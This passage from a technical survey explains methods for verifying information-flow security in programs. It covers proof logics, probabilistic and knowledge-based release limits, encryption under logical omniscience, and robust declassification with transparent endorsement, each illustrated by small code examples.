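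Violet has two practical limits. First, someone has to find the invariants and write the proof, which Ascari and colleagues concede can feel manual and low-level. Second, Violet does not cover runs that never finish. A program that outputs its secret and then loops forever satisfies every statement {P} c {Q} in the logic, because it has no final state for Q to describe. The auction example avoids this problem by stopping after an arbitrary number of rounds, and anyone who verifies a server in Violet should do the same.

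Ascari and colleagues checked the whole development in the proof assistant Rocq. Finding similar rules for building a proof piece by piece is still an open problem for Naumann's safety condition, which compares a run with other input histories.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Reasonable for | What a failed check means |
|---|---|---|
| ENCoVer, or DynCoVer if permissions change | short code without random choices, with bounded loops and a precise policy on what it may release | a violation, with two secrets that demonstrate it (DynCoVer's forgetful query can raise false alarms) |
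| search by Correnson and colleagues | code with random choices, and bugs in programs that run for a long time | a violation, with a run that demonstrates it |
| type system | large programs in which few statements release anything | a leak or a false alarm, and the programmer has to find out which |
| Violet | short, critical code with random keys or unbounded loops | nothing definite, since the proof may just need a better idea |

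Symbolic execution suits a password check or a price calculation, which has few paths and a policy that depends on exactly which fact the program computes. A type system would need the release to be marked in the code and, if it enforces only gradual release, would also accept a program that releases the whole password. For a program of 100,000 lines, a type system is the better choice, because symbolic execution could not explore all the paths, while most of the code handles no secrets and passes the type rules without changes.

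Large programs also contain a few secure functions that the type rules reject. Ascari and colleagues proved the rules of a version of the Volpano, Irvine and Smith system as theorems in Violet. A programmer can therefore prove by hand that one difficult function is secure, such as the one that adds 1 to `l` in both branches, and let the type rules handle the code around it. Ascari and colleagues have tried this only on small examples, and their version replaces `while` loops with loops that repeat a fixed number of times. If this works for a full language, programmers would need to write proofs by hand only for the few functions that perform the releases.

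## What a program that passes the check can still reveal

A program that passes the check satisfies its formula against the observer in the model. That observer never interferes with the program, has unlimited computing power, and considers only which secrets are possible. Real observers guess, repeat their queries, have limited computing time, and tamper with inputs, so a correct result can be misleading.

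### Secrets that remain possible but become unlikely

Let `h` be a secret number from 0 to 99, and let `rnd` choose every number in its range with equal probability:

```
c := rnd(1, 100);
if c <= 99 then out(h) else out(rnd(0, 99))
```

The program outputs `h` with probability 0.99 and a random number otherwise. Suppose it outputs 42. Any secret could have led to this output, so all 100 values remain possible and the program satisfies G(ESP).

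If `h` is 42, the program outputs 42 with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9901. If `h` is any of the other 99 secrets, it outputs 42 with probability 0.0001. An observer who initially considers all secrets equally likely and then sees 42 is therefore 99.01% sure that `h` is 42. If the program runs again on the same secret and outputs 42 again, the probability that `h` is not 42 falls to about one in a million.

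This program fails Halpern and O'Neill's probabilistic condition, which requires that the observer's probability for "h was 42" not change. But the survey program that uses coin flips to hide answers would also fail, because a published "yes" raises the probability of a true "yes" from 1/2 to 3/4. A policy that permits some release has to limit how much the probabilities may change.

### Refusing answers that make guessing too easy

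Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies*, enforce such a limit while a system answers questions about a secret. The system estimates how likely each questioner considers each possible value of the secret, and updates the estimate after every answer. It refuses a question if an answer could make the questioner too sure of the secret.

Suppose an app wants to know whether a user's birthday is in the coming week. All 365 days are equally likely at first, and the policy allows the app at most a 1/2 chance of guessing the birthday. The app asks on day 100, and the answer is yes. The table shows that question and two possible follow-ups.

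| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in days 100 to 106? | 7 days left, chance 1/7 | 358 days left, chance 1/358 | answer |
| Then: is it in days 101 to 107? | 6 days left, chance 1/6 | only day 100 left, certain | refuse |
| Or instead: is it in days 102 to 108? | 5 days left, chance 1/5 | 2 days left, chance 1/2 | answer |

The system refuses the middle question even if the birthday is day 103 and the true answer would be harmless. If it refused only when the birthday was day 100, the refusal would reveal the birthday. The decision therefore depends on every answer the questioner considers possible, not on the actual secret. By the same rule, the system would not run the program with the 99% output under any limit below 99.01%.

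An average over all users understates the risk for some of them. The first question raises the app's average chance of guessing a birthday only from 1/365 to 2/365, but for users with a birthday in that week, the chance rises to 1/7, about 26 times the average.

Exact probabilities take a lot of computation, so Mardziel and colleagues approximate them in a way that never underestimates what the questioner knows. The system may therefore refuse a harmless question.

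The guarantee also depends on the initial estimate. If the app already knows the user's star sign, the system starts with too many possible birthdays and answers too much. A cautious system could keep several estimates and answer only if all of them stay within the limit. Two questioners can also pool their answers, one asking on day 100 and the other on day 101. Tracking them as one person prevents this, but it leads to more refusals for people who never share answers.

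### Limiting how small the knowledge set may become

*Anosy* (Guria, Vazou and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler limit, the size of the knowledge set. The tool extends Haskell programs that already control information flow. In the main example, the secret is a user's location on a grid, and an app asks whether she is within 100 units of a given point, counting horizontal plus vertical distance. The policy requires more than 100 possible locations to remain.

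The user is at (300, 200), so the true answer to each of the three questions below is yes. Together, the first and last answers would reveal her exact location.

| Within 100 units of | Locations left after a yes | Locations that Anosy counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (200, 200) | 20,201 | 6,837 | answer |
| (300, 200) | 5,101 | 2,537 | answer |
| (400, 200) | 1 | 0 | refuse |

The remaining locations form a diamond, which Anosy replaces with a rectangle inside it. If the rectangle contains enough locations, the diamond does too. A solver finds the rectangles at compile time, and a proof checker verifies them. Like the birthday system, Anosy checks the consequences of both answers before it gives one.

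In a test with sequences of questions, Anosy answered at most 7 before it detected a violation. When it combined several rectangles to fit the shape more closely, it answered up to 14.

A limit on how certain an observer can be also sets a minimum number of possible secrets. For example, Mardziel and colleagues consider a rule that nobody may know the exact amount of a bank transaction with more than 0.01% certainty, which requires at least 10,000 possible amounts. The program with the 99% output shows that the reverse is false, because it leaves all 100 secrets possible. Anosy accepts only yes-or-no questions without random choices, but even then a set of 101 possible locations protects a user poorly if she spends most of her time at one of them. Neither limit takes into account how close together the remaining values are, so if the unit is a metre, all 101 locations could be inside one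 house.

### Permitted answers that add up

Suppose a policy lets a cash machine reveal whether a guess at a four-digit PIN is right, and does not limit the number of guesses. A program that reads guesses in a loop and outputs "right" or "wrong" after each one complies with the policy. Yet an attacker who tries the numbers in turn learns the PIN after at most 9,999 guesses.

Delimited release and ESPM reject the wallet attack described earlier, in which a loop changes the secret between comparisons. Here the loop doesn't change the secret, and the policy permits every output. The mistake is in the policy, since the 10,000 permitted comparisons together determine the PIN. A checker compares the program with the policy, so it finds no violation.

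The policy can instead release only whether the PIN equals the first, second or third guess. After three wrong guesses, 9,997 PINs must remain possible forever, and a program that answers a fourth guess violates the policy.

This limit applies to a single run of the program. If the machine starts a new run for each customer session, the attacker gets three more guesses every time the card goes in. The model therefore has to cover all sessions, with a counter that carries over from one to the next. Even then, an attacker with access to 10,000 accounts can try three PINs on each without exceeding any account's limit. If the PINs are random, this opens three accounts on average.

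Limits on certainty or on the size of the knowledge set do not suit a PIN check. The answer "right" leaves only one possible PIN, so a system that tests both answers against the limit would refuse the first guess. These limits work for questions such as "is she nearby?", where neither answer reveals her exact location.

### Encrypted secrets

Logical omniscience, the cautious assumption that the observer draws every possible conclusion, makes encryption look useless.

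Suppose a program encrypts a secret message of 1,000 bits with a random 128-bit key and outputs the result. Each key decrypts the output to one message, so at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 messages remain possible. If the message is ordinary English, probably only one of these makes sense. The observer in the logic then knows the message, and the program violates G(ESP). A real observer who tried 10^18 keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

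Adding the encrypted message to the released facts to make the program pass is dangerous. For a logically omniscient observer, the encrypted message determines the original, so a program that outputs the original in plain text would also comply.

Askarov and Sabelfeld solve this problem with an extension of gradual release in which the observer cannot tell two encrypted messages apart until the program releases their keys, even if the contents differ. Encryption therefore leaves the knowledge set unchanged, and the set may shrink when the program releases a key.

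| Program, after `k := newkey()` | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `l := encrypt(k, h)` | accepts | the observer cannot read `l` |
| `l := encrypt(k, h); l2 := h` | rejects | the last assignment reveals `h`, and no key release permits this |
| `l := encrypt(k, h); release(k); l2 := h` | accepts | the observer could already decrypt `l` after the release |

Treating all encrypted messages as alike would go too far. In this program, the observer sees `x` and `y`:

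```
x := encrypt(k1, h1);
if h then y := encrypt(k2, h2) else y := x
```

If `x` and `y` are equal, the observer learns that `h` is false without decrypting anything. Askarov and Sabelfeld's model therefore includes the random starting value that real encryption schemes use. Two encrypted messages look alike only if they have the same starting value, so the observer can still tell a copy from a fresh encryption, and gradual release rejects the program.

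The definition also accounts for keys inside messages. If a message encrypted with `k1` contains `k2`, releasing `k1` also releases `k2`. This suits a film distributor who sends out an encrypted film early and publishes the key on the release date. However, the definition assumes that the encryption is unbreakable, so a program can satisfy it even with a cipher that any laptop can break.

Protocol researchers met the same problem in BAN logic, which began as a set of inference rules without a model of the protocols. Suppose the string `c` is the encryption of "yes" under the key `k`. This is a mathematical fact, so it is true in every possible situation, and under the usual definition of K every agent knows it. An agent that receives `c` would then know that it contains "yes", even without the key.

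*Logical Omniscience in the Semantics of BAN Logic* (2005), by Cohen and Dam, addresses this. *An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics* (2017) describes their approach as a use of counterpart theory, in which an object in one situation can correspond to a different object in another. For an agent without the key, the counterpart of `c` may be an encryption of "no", so the agent does not know what `c` contains. The 2017 paper keeps the usual definition of K but lets agents be uncertain about how the encryption works, so the agent considers some situations possible in which `c` is not an encryption of "yes".

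Another remedy is to model the observer's computing power explicitly. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* gives each agent an algorithm, and the agent knows, in the practical sense, only what that algorithm can work out. For example, the algorithm might decrypt messages with keys the agent has but be unable to factor large numbers. The paper also keeps the ordinary notion of knowledge to describe what could happen in the protocol. The result of the check depends on the algorithm chosen, since a program that is safe from a weak algorithm may not be safe from a better one.

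### An observer who also acts

A release policy can be precise about what a program may reveal and still leave the attacker in control of it. Suppose an attacker chooses `u`, which is 0 or 1, and the policy permits the release of the secret bit `s`:

```
if u = 1 then out(s) else skip
```

The program complies with the policy, but the attacker decides whether the release happens. Robust declassification forbids this. It compares four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacker inputs. If one input lets the attacker tell the two secrets apart, the other must too. Here `u = 1` does and `u = 0` does not, so the program fails. The program `out(s)` passes because the attacker has no influence over it. Robust declassification does not limit how much a program reveals, so it can complement a release policy but not replace one.

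It also rejects the credit card program from the first section, in which the attacker chooses which four digits to see. Unfortunately, it rejects an ordinary password check as well. Guessing "tulip" lets the attacker tell the passwords "tulip" and "maple" apart, but guessing "rose" does not, so the attacker's input affects what they learn.

Programmers get around this by endorsing the guess, meaning that the program treats it as trusted from then on. This assumes that the user knows what she has typed. But an attacker who has intercepted somebody's encrypted password might submit it without being able to read it, and a program that decrypts its input would let the attacker in. Similarly, some encryption schemes allow a bidder in an auction to alter a rival's encrypted bid so that it decrypts to one more than the original, and so to win without learning what the rival bid.

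Transparent endorsement rules out such attacks by requiring that secrets an agent cannot read do not affect whether the agent influences trusted data. If `t` is trusted and `s` is secret from the agent who controls `u`, the program `t := u` satisfies this requirement, but `if s = 1 then t := u` does not. In 2017, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden combined transparent endorsement with robust declassification, which stops untrusted data from affecting what a program reveals, and called the combination nonmalleable information flow.

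### Operators for reading and writing

The formulas of Balliu and colleagues cannot express these requirements, because their observer can watch the program but not influence it. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (Soloviev, Balliu and Guanciale, 2023) adds operators for what an agent can change and what it is permitted to change. An agent acts only once, by setting the variables it controls before the program starts. The paper also models attackers who insert code. Their code is stored in one of these variables, and the program interprets it.

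In place of their symbols, two names are enough here:

- CAN φ means that the agent can set its variables at the start so that φ is true.
- FIXED φ means that φ is true at every point whose history differs from the present one only in the agent's own variables.

K and L refer to what the agent can read, as before. The formulas must be true for every fact φ that stays true once it is true.

| Requirement | Formula |
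|---|---|
| nothing leaks | if F K φ, then K F φ |
| robust declassification | if CAN F K φ, then F K φ |
| transparent endorsement | if L(F FIXED φ and CAN not F φ), then F FIXED φ and CAN not F φ |

The formula in the first row requires that if the agent will learn a fact, it already knows that the fact is going to be true. The two-output program violates this requirement in the run with `h = 2`.

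When an agent is permitted to know exactly what it can observe, the formula for robust declassification requires that the agent learn, in the actual run, anything it could learn by acting differently. In the example's run with `u = 0` and `s = 1`, the agent never learns that `s` was 1, but it would have learned this if it had set `u` to 1, so the program violates the formula.

Here φ must not depend on the agent's own choices. Otherwise the harmless program `out(s)` would fail the check if the agent also controlled an unused variable `u`. By setting `u` to 1, the agent could learn "u was 1 and s was 1", which it cannot know in a run where `u` is 0.

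In the last row, "F FIXED φ and CAN not F φ" describes an agent's influence on trusted data. Suppose `t` starts at 0, `u` starts at 1, and the program is `t := u`. The assignment changes `t` to 1. The agent may not alter `t`, and only `u = 1` leads to this history, so "u was 1" is fixed. But the agent could have set `u` to 0, so it has influenced `t`. The formula requires that the agent has such influence whenever it considers this possible. The program `if s = 1 then t := u` violates this when `s` is 0, because the agent cannot rule out that `s` is 1. For this formula, φ must not depend on secrets that the agent cannot read.

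Soloviev and colleagues prove that these properties match established definitions that compare runs, once they adjust the formulas for runs that never end. The adjustment exposed a weakness in one of the established definitions:

```
if u = 1 then out(s) else (while true do skip)
```

The usual version of robust declassification ignores any group of four runs if one of them never ends. Every group of four with different values of `u` contains an endless run, so the program passes, although the attacker learns the secret by setting `u` to 1. Soloviev and colleagues argue that the program should fail, and they give an alternative formula that rejects it.

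They also found that transparent endorsement accepts `if s = 1 then t1 := u else t2 := u`, because the agent influences a trusted variable whatever the value of `s`. If a later piece of code relies on `t1` alone, the secret determines whether the agent's input reaches it. Combining the two pieces can therefore be unacceptable even if each is acceptable on its own.

The framework covers only deterministic programs and treats random choices as extra inputs. Its properties concern what is possible, however improbable, so a program can pass even if its output makes some secret values much more likely than others. Soloviev and colleagues suggest replacing the knowledge operator K with operators for degrees of certainty. They wrote the formulas for clarity and for proofs, and leave efficient model checking to future work.
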